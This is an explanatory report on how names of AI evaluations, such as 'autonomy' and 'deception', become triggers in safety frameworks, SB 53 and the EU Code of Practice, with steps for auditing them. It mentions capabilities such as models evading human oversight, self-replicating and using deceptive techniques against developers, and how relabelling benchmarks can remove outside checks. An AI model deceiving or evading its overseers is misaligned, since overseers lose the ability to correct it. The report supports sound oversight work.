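# How the names of AI evaluations enter safety frameworks and laws, and how to audit their effect

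## What evaluations, labels and regulatory triggers are

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside tester runs on an AI model to find out what the model can do or how it tends to behave. It consists of tasks, such as repairing a program, changing a person's mind about a tax, or giving an honest account of a job that went wrong. Each task has a scoring rule. Testers usually report the scores for many tasks together under a name, or label, such as "autonomy", "persuasion" or "deception".

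The words used to name AI evaluations also appear in AI companies' safety policies and in laws. A company may have to tighten its security, delay a release or notify a regulator because one of its models has reached a certain level of autonomy. But different people often choose the evaluation tasks and write the rule, and they may mean different things by "autonomy".

### From a task to a duty

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its new model twenty coding tasks. One task is to find the fault in a web server, another is to move a database to a new format, and a program marks each result pass or fail. The model passes fourteen of the twenty, or 70%. Because it worked without human help, the developer's staff file the tasks under "autonomy" and publish the 70% under that heading. The company's safety policy has a risk category of the same name, with a level at which a model can carry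 out substantial projects unsupervised. Staff had already decided that 60% on the coding tasks would count as reaching that level. So the company must now strengthen its protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and delay the release until outside reviewers have seen the results.

An evaluation leads to a regulatory or policy duty in five steps. A tester scores tasks, someone groups the scores under a name, the name matches a category in a policy, the category has a threshold, and reaching the threshold triggers a duty. Only the first step is measurement in the ordinary sense, while the others are decisions about words and cut-offs.

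Suppose a colleague objects that repairing web servers requires little autonomy. She proposes twenty other tasks, such as renting a server on a fixed budget, copying a program onto it, keeping it running for a week, and earning enough online to pay the bill. These are harder, so she suggests a cut-off of 40%. The model passes five of them, or 25%, so the result triggers no obligations for the company. The model, the label and the written description of the threshold have not changed.

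Her proposal is plausible. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, lists the risks that each company's policy covered in December 2025. Anthropic's policy covered autonomous AI research and development. The policy of Magic, a coding company, covered autonomous replication and adaptation, which concerns models that copy themselves across servers and bring in revenue. Microsoft's policy covered "advanced autonomy", which included AI research.

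### Frameworks, system cards and triggers

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of capability, described in the framework, that calls for stronger safeguards. METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

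Most companies write their thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's, in the version METR quoted, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That threshold includes no score, so someone has to decide which test results would show that a model has reached it. xAI and Magic relied much more heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring metric. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science of testing is at an early stage.

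Developers report the results in a system card, or model card, published with the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats such a card as a good source for the test protocol that the developer declares, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

A trigger is a condition that, once met, puts a duty on a developer under a framework or a law. Crossing a capability threshold is one kind of trigger. Others don't depend on evaluations. For example, under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers of general-purpose AI can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, a provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Thresholds set by companies have also begun to have legal effect, because California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) requires large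 developers to publish a framework that covers these thresholds and to comply with it.

### Capability and propensity

A label may refer to a capability or a propensity, and the word alone often doesn't show which. A capability is what a model can do when testers push it to do its best, for instance by giving it tools, better prompts or more computing time. A propensity is what a model tends to do without any push. The Code of Practice lists deceiving people as both. A model could easily be good at deceiving people but have little tendency to do it.

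Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capability with a standard formula from psychological testing. If θ is the model's capability and b the difficulty of a task, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a sets how steeply the chance rises. More capability never lowers the chance. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so success is most likely within a band and less likely on either side of it. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A model that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that is too risk-seeking takes the 1% chance of $500, which is worth $5 on average. The 50% chance of $30 is the best option because it is worth $15 on average.

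A rule of the form "at or above this level" therefore suits a capability better than it suits a propensity in general. This may not matter much for the tendencies that worry regulators, such as deceiving overseers, because nobody wants a minimum level of them. A more important problem, raised in the same paper, is that most propensity tests report a single rate, such as how often a model gave a biased answer, and that rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. A test of lying with more situations in which lying is advantageous could produce a higher rate from the same model. The four propensities that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured (a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge) are far removed from catastrophic risk. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds others from psychometric research, but the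 method is still new.

### What a label stands for

Social scientists met this problem long ago when measuring intelligence, ideology and democracy, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A construct is the property that testers want to measure. An operationalisation is one choice of tasks, scoring and cut-off that stands in for the construct. In the invented case, autonomy is the construct. The coding tasks with the 60% cut-off and the server tasks with the 40% cut-off are two operationalisations of it.

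Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) uses intelligence as an example. A model that does well on an intelligence benchmark with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but if the benchmark's validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) raises a similar concern about whether deception tests detect true deception or only memorisation.

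Testers should define a label explicitly before they write tasks for it, but they often skip this step. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from political science with four levels: the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure what the definition describes, and the measurements. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. Testers first pick the groups and define "demeaning" through particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal. They then write instructions for the people who will count the patterns. Policymakers, users and the people affected can debate whether the definition captures what people care about, while whether the instruments fit the definition is mostly a question for specialists. A developer who goes straight from the word "autonomy" to twenty coding tasks has implicitly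 chosen a definition without that debate. There is usually something to debate, because broad names such as "reasoning" or "fairness" have several reasonable definitions, as *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) points out.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared how they ranked the models. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked the models quite differently, so two buyers who looked at different benchmarks could disagree about which model was safest. Two benchmarks that disagree may both be sound and measure different things under one name. The researchers did the grouping themselves, and they left out every benchmark whose tasks need more than a single exchange with the model, which excludes the long, many-step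 tasks usually labelled "autonomy".

For capability benchmarks they found nearly the reverse. Rankings on one reasoning test, for example, matched rankings on tests of other capabilities about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. The choice of tasks can still matter, because a duty depends on whether a particular model scores above or below a threshold. Two tests can rank fifty models identically and still have cut-offs that place the same model above the threshold on one test and below it on the other.

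### An older warning about names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about colleagues who named parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

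*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extended the complaint to tests. Researchers had named benchmarks after reading comprehension and language understanding, and when models beat the human scores on them, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and models could do well on many of them by using statistical shortcuts. Models have improved enormously since 2021, but the point about names does not depend on how good they are.

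With a safety threshold, the error can go in either direction. A high score on easy tasks called "autonomy" may lead to costly safeguards on a harmless model, and a low score on badly chosen tasks given the same name may reassure people about a dangerous one. McDermott's remedy still works as a check. An auditor can replace "autonomy" with G0034 throughout the test report and see whether anyone would still connect the result to the duty.

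### When a label decides an outcome

A label decides an outcome if a different but equally defensible set of tasks under the same name would have changed the duty, as in the invented case. It also decides the outcome if the duty follows from the name regardless of what the testers measured. For example, a rule might require developers to send the regulator every evaluation they file under "autonomy". A developer who filed the same twenty coding tasks under "software engineering" would have nothing to send, although the tasks and scores had not changed.

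The two sets of tasks must be equally defensible because someone can always find tasks that reverse a result, for example by making them impossible. Both sets therefore have to fit the written description of the threshold, and people who know the field have to be able to justify each set before they see any scores. Reasonable people will still disagree about some sets, and a finding that the label decided the result is only as strong as the case for the alternative tasks.

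The label may not affect the company's duty. If the model had passed nineteen of the coding tasks and sixteen of the server tasks, it would have cleared both cut-offs, and the company would have had the same duty whichever set was used. If the same holds for every other defensible set of tasks, the duty depends on the model's results, and "autonomy" is only a convenient name for what was tested.

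The remaining possibility is that experts weigh the scores with other evidence and decide for themselves, without any score determining the outcome. This appears to be common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Adding safeguards for that reason is different from adding them because a score crossed a threshold. The same report cites an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, most of which combined numerical metrics with experts' qualitative judgement.

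Judgement and measurement are hard to separate in such cases. The three companies could presumably have ruled the danger out if the models had failed every biology task, so the test results had some influence on the outcome. The label can still affect an outcome that rests on judgement, since experts who have to say whether a model is "autonomous" may be responding to the word itself. The balance between judgement and measurement may also differ from company to company. A framework that ties its threshold to a benchmark score leaves little room for judgement when a model is assessed, but the outcome depends heavily on who picked the benchmark. Qualitative thresholds like Microsoft's are more likely to leave room for judgement during the assessment and to depend less on who picked the benchmark.

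### The steps of the audit

An audit of a label works backwards from the duty, because a label that no duty depends on can do little regulatory harm. The steps, in order, are these:

1. Find the duty. Locate the exact clause, in a framework, a code or a law, under which an evaluation result obliges a developer to do something, and note who decides whether the condition is met.
2. Trace the word. Follow the label back from that clause through company policy to the research papers it came from, and record each place where its meaning shifts.
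3. Check the tasks. Read what the model had to do, how the testers scored it and where they put the cut-off, then ask whether this measures the construct or only something near it.
4. Test what settled the outcome. Put another defensible set of tasks under the same name, then take the name away and keep the tasks, and look for a record of experts who overrode or filled in the scores.
5. Report the finding with its evidence: label, measurement, expert judgement, or a public record too thin to tell.

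## Finding the duties that depend on an evaluation

An audit starts with the text of a rule. Laws usually mark a duty with "shall" and codes of practice with "will", so an auditor can underline those verbs and work out what has to be true before each duty applies. Some of these conditions may be in the same sentence, after "if", "when" or "unless". The rest are often in the definitions. SB 53, for example, requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework, and the definition of that phrase contains two numerical conditions.

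A duty depends on an evaluation only if a different result would have created or removed the duty. Many duties concern evaluations but do not depend on the results. For example, if a law requires developers to test every new model and publish a summary, they must publish it whether the model scores 5% or 95%. Duties that a result can remove are easy to overlook because drafters tend to put exemptions in appendices.

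The conditions that trigger these duties are mostly of six kinds: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, a named capability (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), a benchmark score, an observed behaviour (something the model did in use), and whatever the developer has promised in its own framework. One duty can depend on several of these, and some duties also wait for an event such as a model's release. An evaluation's name can affect whether a duty applies far more when the rule describes a capability in words than when it depends on revenue, which the name cannot change.

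### California's two numbers

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The statute's text appears in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

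The thresholds for computing power and revenue don't depend on evaluations. A developer that meets both has to publish a framework even if its models show no dangerous capabilities in any test, and renaming the tests would not change that duty.

Legislators considered giving capabilities a more explicit role. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, committee amendments in July 2025 required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and transparency reports, and to disclose when a model exceeded one. Another Assembly analysis lists later amendments that raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk".

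The final act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

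### Models below the compute line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This bears directly on who and what SB 53 covers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's line "In many cases they used considerably less". It also reports a clarification on Twitter from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first run.

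The clarification matters because SB 53 counts those later stages too. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. Another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would raise it to 1.1 × 10^26 and make the model a frontier model. The definition does not mention the computing used when a large model writes training data for a smaller one, so a small model trained on that data could well stay below the threshold.

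Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because its revenue is far above $500 million and training a single model above the compute threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute.

Most of the duties do not apply to the smaller models, though. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it must report a critical safety incident within 15 days if the incident involves a frontier model. The statute only encourages incident reports for other foundation models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and injured someone, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state. Such a model cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense,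 because the definition refers to frontier models. No evaluation result can make these duties apply to the model, whatever the testers call the evaluation.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, but it is less clear what that means when the framework promises to cover all of the company's models. On a broad reading, the promise would bind the company for smaller models too, while a narrow reading would limit the duty to frontier models. To the extent that the answer depends on definitions, the narrow reading seems stronger, because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks and only frontier models can pose those risks, though a court might still disagree.

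Outsiders can't easily tell which side of the line a model falls on. Nesov guessed that several Claude Opus models were below it, and Kaplan noted that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An auditor who relied on such estimates could have wrongly concluded that SB 53 covered a model. When California reviews the act's definitions each year, it has to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

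With a compute threshold, developers know before training starts whether they will cross it, and nobody has to argue about the meaning of "autonomy". But the threshold becomes less reliable as better algorithms produce the same capability from less computing power. backslashN concluded that Anthropic's figures were bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power.

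Kaplan mainly discussed pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. One difficulty, which may or may not be among the three, is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss would be as hard to shift by changing a label as a limit on computing power, but it could miss a large part of what makes a model dangerous.

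### When the developer writes the trigger

Labels enter SB 53 through the framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer therefore chooses the words, tests and cut-offs, and the statute requires it to follow them. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

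Legislators intended this division of labour. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to verify what they report. According to the report, one choice California faces as it puts the law into practice is how detailed the frameworks should be.

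Whether a framework defines a threshold by a general capability or by a specific test result affects how easily anyone can enforce its promises. One framework might promise stronger security if a model shows "high autonomy", while another promises it if a model completes 12 of 20 listed server tasks. Under the first, staff could decide that a model with excellent coding scores is not highly autonomous, and an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. A 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex involved framework wording of this sort. A breach of the second would be much easier to prove, but the law would hold the company to the listed tasks even if they measured autonomy badly. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the thresholds.

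A developer can also change the commitments in its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a developer that expects its next model to cross the "autonomy" threshold could redefine the threshold first, provided it explains the change publicly. An auditor needs dated copies of the framework and should apply the version that was in force when the model was released.

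Evaluation names can also enter legally required documents through system cards. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, before or when it deploys a frontier model. The developer may do this in a system card, whose headings then become part of the required document, although the duty to publish does not depend on any score. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer reported easy coding tasks under "autonomy" and concluded that the model could not act alone, someone might argue that the heading misled readers. The developer would have a good defence if it had chosen the name reasonably and in good faith, because the statute exempts such statements.

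Some of the evidence is not public. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A model that a company uses only internally could therefore cross a threshold without the public seeing the label or the score.

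The incident clause depends on behaviour instead. A critical safety incident includes theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that injures or kills someone. These are mostly real-world events, so a test's name has little influence on whether they qualify. A fourth type, in which a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer, is defined using the word "deceptive", which is also an evaluation label.

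California may soon take some of this choice from companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If legislators adopt this proposal, a legal duty will depend on the label "recursive self-improvement", and the state will have to decide which tests show it.

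### Europe's lower line and longer list

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

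Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Under SB 53 the operation count settles whether a model is a frontier model, but a provider in the EU whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that, because of its particular characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

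A model below the threshold can still come under the EU's rules. The European Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act requires the Commission to consider criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it.

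One item in Annex XIII covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it adapts to new tasks, its level of autonomy, and the tools it can use. A label could directly influence a legal decision here, because officials may notice a score only if testers published it under "autonomy". The influence is probably modest, since the Commission weighs the criteria together and none of them has a passing score.

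The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* then sets out how providers who sign it will meet the duties. Every signatory must assess four risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A low score does not remove a risk from this list, and a provider that renamed all its manipulation tests would still have to assess manipulation.

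The names matter more when the provider decides which evidence belongs to which risk. Deception, for instance, appears in the descriptions of both loss of control and harmful manipulation. A test in which a model lies to its developer about its work fits loss of control better, while a test in which it tricks voters fits harmful manipulation. A provider that grouped both tests under "deception" could end up using one good result to support two different conclusions.

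Signatories also write two kinds of trigger themselves. Their frameworks must specify the points at which they will run lighter evaluations, such as dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. The results can lead to a deeper assessment. Frameworks must also set out risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would need, much as an SB 53 framework describes capability thresholds. Under the Code, unlike under SB 53, at least one outside body can read the whole framework, because the EU's AI Office receives it without redactions. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

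### When low scores remove an outside check

Appendix 2.2 of the Code deserves the closest reading of any provision in these laws and codes, because benchmark scores appear in the rule itself. It defines when a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model on one systemic risk. If the new model qualifies, the provider does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office and the repeat full assessment that accompanies it. The provider must still do a full assessment before first putting a model on the market, but may reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply.

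There are three conditions. First, the provider must not reasonably foresee any materially different way the risk could arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all "relevant" light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. Third, the provider must know of no difference between the models, for example in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

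The word "relevant" leaves much of the decision to the provider. For example, a hypothetical provider might compare a new model with last year's for loss-of-control risk. The new model scores 71% on short programming problems, compared with 72% for the old one, and 40% on a quiz about how AI models work, compared with 41%. On a test that requires a model to keep servers running for a week, the new model scores 38% and the old one 29%. The new model meets the benchmark condition if only the first two tests count as relevant. If the server test also counts, the model fails unless the provider can show that the nine-point rise is minor and brings no material increase in risk.

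A new model meets the condition if its score on every relevant benchmark is at most the reference model's score plus a small margin. Removing a benchmark from the list can turn a failure into a pass but never the reverse, so a provider that wants the exemption has a reason to keep the list short. Suppose a new model had an 80% chance of meeting the condition on any one benchmark, and the results were independent. It would pass with three benchmarks about 51% of the time (0.8³) and with ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Real benchmark results are correlated, so adding benchmarks would reduce the chance of passing by less than this. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models differently, which suggests that adding benchmarks would still reduce it.

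The label also has an effect, because the comparison is made separately for each risk. A provider that labels the server test "cyber offence" may leave it out of the comparison for loss of control. Outside evaluators then have no required role in testing for loss of control, even though no score has changed.

The choice of benchmark matters more under Appendix 2.2 than anywhere else in the rules, mainly because a poor choice there can remove the outsiders who would otherwise test the model again and might discover the error. The error is therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

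The Code contains two protections. A provider that had seen the nine-point gain on the server test would know the models differed, so it would have trouble meeting the third condition even if it left the test off its list. But a provider that had never run the test wouldn't know about the gain. The Code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information about the reference model. Neither protection requires all providers to run a common list of benchmarks.

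The choice of reference model can matter too. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Later models can serve once they have completed the assessment and the AI Office has received the report. Each new model could therefore score slightly higher than the last and then become the reference for the next. After ten increases of half a percentage point, the newest model would score five points above the original, though no single comparison had shown a meaningful rise.

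This applies mainly to cheaper versions and minor updates. A new flagship model that beats its predecessor on every serious benchmark can't qualify, and flagships cause the most concern. But a small model can do harm if millions of people use it, and a provider may release many small models for each flagship.

### New York and the federal government

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53 and set its start date as January 1, 2027. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.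 A label can therefore affect a New York duty in much the same way as a Californian one. New York requires incident reports sooner than California does, within 72 hours.

The federal government's testing framework is much harder to audit. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

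In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials act on a benchmark score, a named capability or their own judgement. An auditor should record that there is too little public information to tell, and should not infer a trigger from what happened to Anthropic's models, since several rules could have produced the same outcome.

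### Which triggers a label can move

| Trigger | Kind | Can a label move it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: more than 10^26 training operations | Compute | No |
| SB 53: more than $500 million in annual revenue | Revenue | No |
| SB 53: thresholds in the developer's framework | Own framework, usually with named capabilities | Yes, especially if the thresholds are in words |
| SB 53: report when a frontier model is deployed | Compute and release | No, but labels shape what the report contains |
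| SB 53: critical safety incident | Observed behaviour | Seldom, though "deceptive techniques" needs interpreting |
| AI Act, Article 51: more than 10^25 training operations | Compute | No |
| AI Act, Annex XIII: designation by the Commission | Mixed, including benchmarks, autonomy and number of users | Somewhat, as one factor among several |
| Code of Practice: four specified risks | Named risks | Not the duty to assess them, but it can affect which tests count |
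| Code of Practice: risk tiers | Own framework | Yes |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 2.2: "similarly safe or safer" | Benchmark scores | Yes, through the choice of "relevant" benchmarks |
| RAISE Act | Compute, revenue and own framework | Only through the developer's framework |
| US federal testing framework | Unpublished in November 2026 | Impossible to tell |

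## Tracing a label from research papers to company policy and law

After finding a duty that a label could affect, an auditor next traces where the label came from and checks whether its meaning changed along the way. If it did, a sound test may be evidence about something other than what the duty covers.

### Comparing dated versions

The auditor starts by collecting dated versions of every document that might contain the label: research papers, company frameworks, government papers, drafts of a law or code, and the final text. Companies sometimes edit web pages without notice, so it helps to record both the publication date and the date each copy was saved. For each version, the auditor writes down the exact wording, the definition (or the lack of one), and the list in which the label appears. The list matters because the same label can name a capability, a propensity, a risk or a condition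 of use.

The auditor then compares each version with the next and identifies what changed. Drafters may copy an item, rename it, merge it with another, split it, remove it or bring it back. They may also move it from a list of capabilities to a list of propensities, which changes what testers have to look for.

Two documents can use the same word independently, so the auditor also needs evidence that one borrowed from the other. The best evidence is a citation or a drafting note that names the source. A shared author is weaker evidence, because it shows that someone knew the earlier document but not that anyone used it. If the only evidence is similar wording, its strength depends on how unusual that wording is. Nearly every list of AI dangers includes cyberattacks, so their appearance in two lists is little evidence of borrowing. A shared odd phrase, or the same three terms together in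 one line, is much harder to explain by chance.

### How the Code's main risks changed

The EU's Code of Practice is a good document to practise on because its drafters published three drafts and explained many of their changes. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March, and the final Code came out in July. The first draft received 354 submissions and the second received 336.

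The first draft required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft cut the list to five by merging automated AI research into loss of control, which it renamed "loss of human oversight". The third draft dropped discrimination, leaving four. In a note, the drafters explained that some of the risks they had considered were serious but that other parts of the AI Act, or other laws such as the GDPR, dealt with them better. They also restored the name "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer.

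The label came back with a broader meaning. In November 2024 "loss of control" meant an inability to control powerful autonomous models, and automated AI research was a separate risk. By March 2025 the label also covered models that do AI research on their own and could produce new models without adequate safeguards. A provider that tested its model's ability to do AI research could have filed the results under the separate risk in the first draft, but would probably file them under loss of control in the final Code. An auditor who compared only those two versions would see the same label in both and might assume that nothing had changed.

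### The Code's fourteen capabilities

Appendix 1.3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists fourteen model capabilities as potential sources of systemic risk. These capabilities have less force than the four main risks, because a signatory considers them only when identifying risks, and having one of them does not by itself trigger a safeguard for a model.

An obvious possible source of the list is the table of nine "dangerous capabilities" in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They proposed that developers test for these capabilities, test separately whether a model tends to use them harmfully, and use the results in decisions about training, release and security. The table describes what each capability "could include" but does not specify tests or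 cut-offs.

The AI Act is another candidate. Recital 110, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, describes what systemic risks may involve, and the Code cites it alongside its own lists. Annex XIII, which guides the Commission when it designates models, also names several model properties.

| Code, Appendix 1.3.1 | Shevlane and colleagues | AI Act | First two drafts of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
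| 1. Offensive cyber | Cyber-offense | Recital 110 | In both |
| 2. CBRN and other weapons | Weapons acquisition | Recital 110 | In both |
| 3. Serious infringement of fundamental rights | None | Article 3(65), as an effect | Not in the capability lists |
| 4. Manipulate, persuade or deceive | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Only disinformation, in recital 110 | In both, but the second omits deception |
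| 5. Operate autonomously | No separate entry | Recital 110 and Annex XIII | In both, as "autonomy" |
| 6. Learn new tasks | None | Annex XIII | In both |
| 7. Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | Long-horizon planning; perhaps political strategy | None | In both |
| 8. Self-reasoning | Situational awareness | None | "Situational awareness", then "self-reasoning" |
| 9. Evade human oversight | Partly, under self-proliferation | Loosely, as "issues of control" in recital 110 | Second draft, in the description of a risk |
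| 10. Self-replicate, self-improve or modify its own environment | Self-proliferation | Self-replication, in recital 110 | In both, in similar words |
| 11. Automate AI research | AI development | Training other models, in recital 110 | A separate risk, then a capability |
| 12. Process several modalities | None | Recital 110 | In both, but not as a capability |
| 13. Use tools | None | Recital 110 and Annex XIII | Only access to tools, not as a capability |
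| 14. Control physical systems | None | Recital 110 | Second draft, among additional risks |

Seven of the fourteen items match entries in the 2023 paper, and together they cover eight of its nine capabilities. The ninth, political strategy, appears at most in the words "forecasting, or strategising". The paper's example of political strategy was a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Item 9 is a partial match, because the paper mentions models that exploit the limits of monitoring systems. The other six items have no real counterpart in the paper. The omission of tools was partly deliberate, since Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet.

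Most of those six probably came from the Act. The first draft lists "Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks", and Annex XIII names the same three properties together. The immediate source of "autonomy" in this list therefore seems to be the legislators' criteria for classifying models rather than safety research.

The drafters split that line in the final Code. Autonomy and learning became items 5 and 6, while scalability moved to the list of affordances, which are features of a model's set-up and surroundings, such as access to tools, that affect what it can do. Modalities (the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text and images) moved from the list of affordances to item 12.

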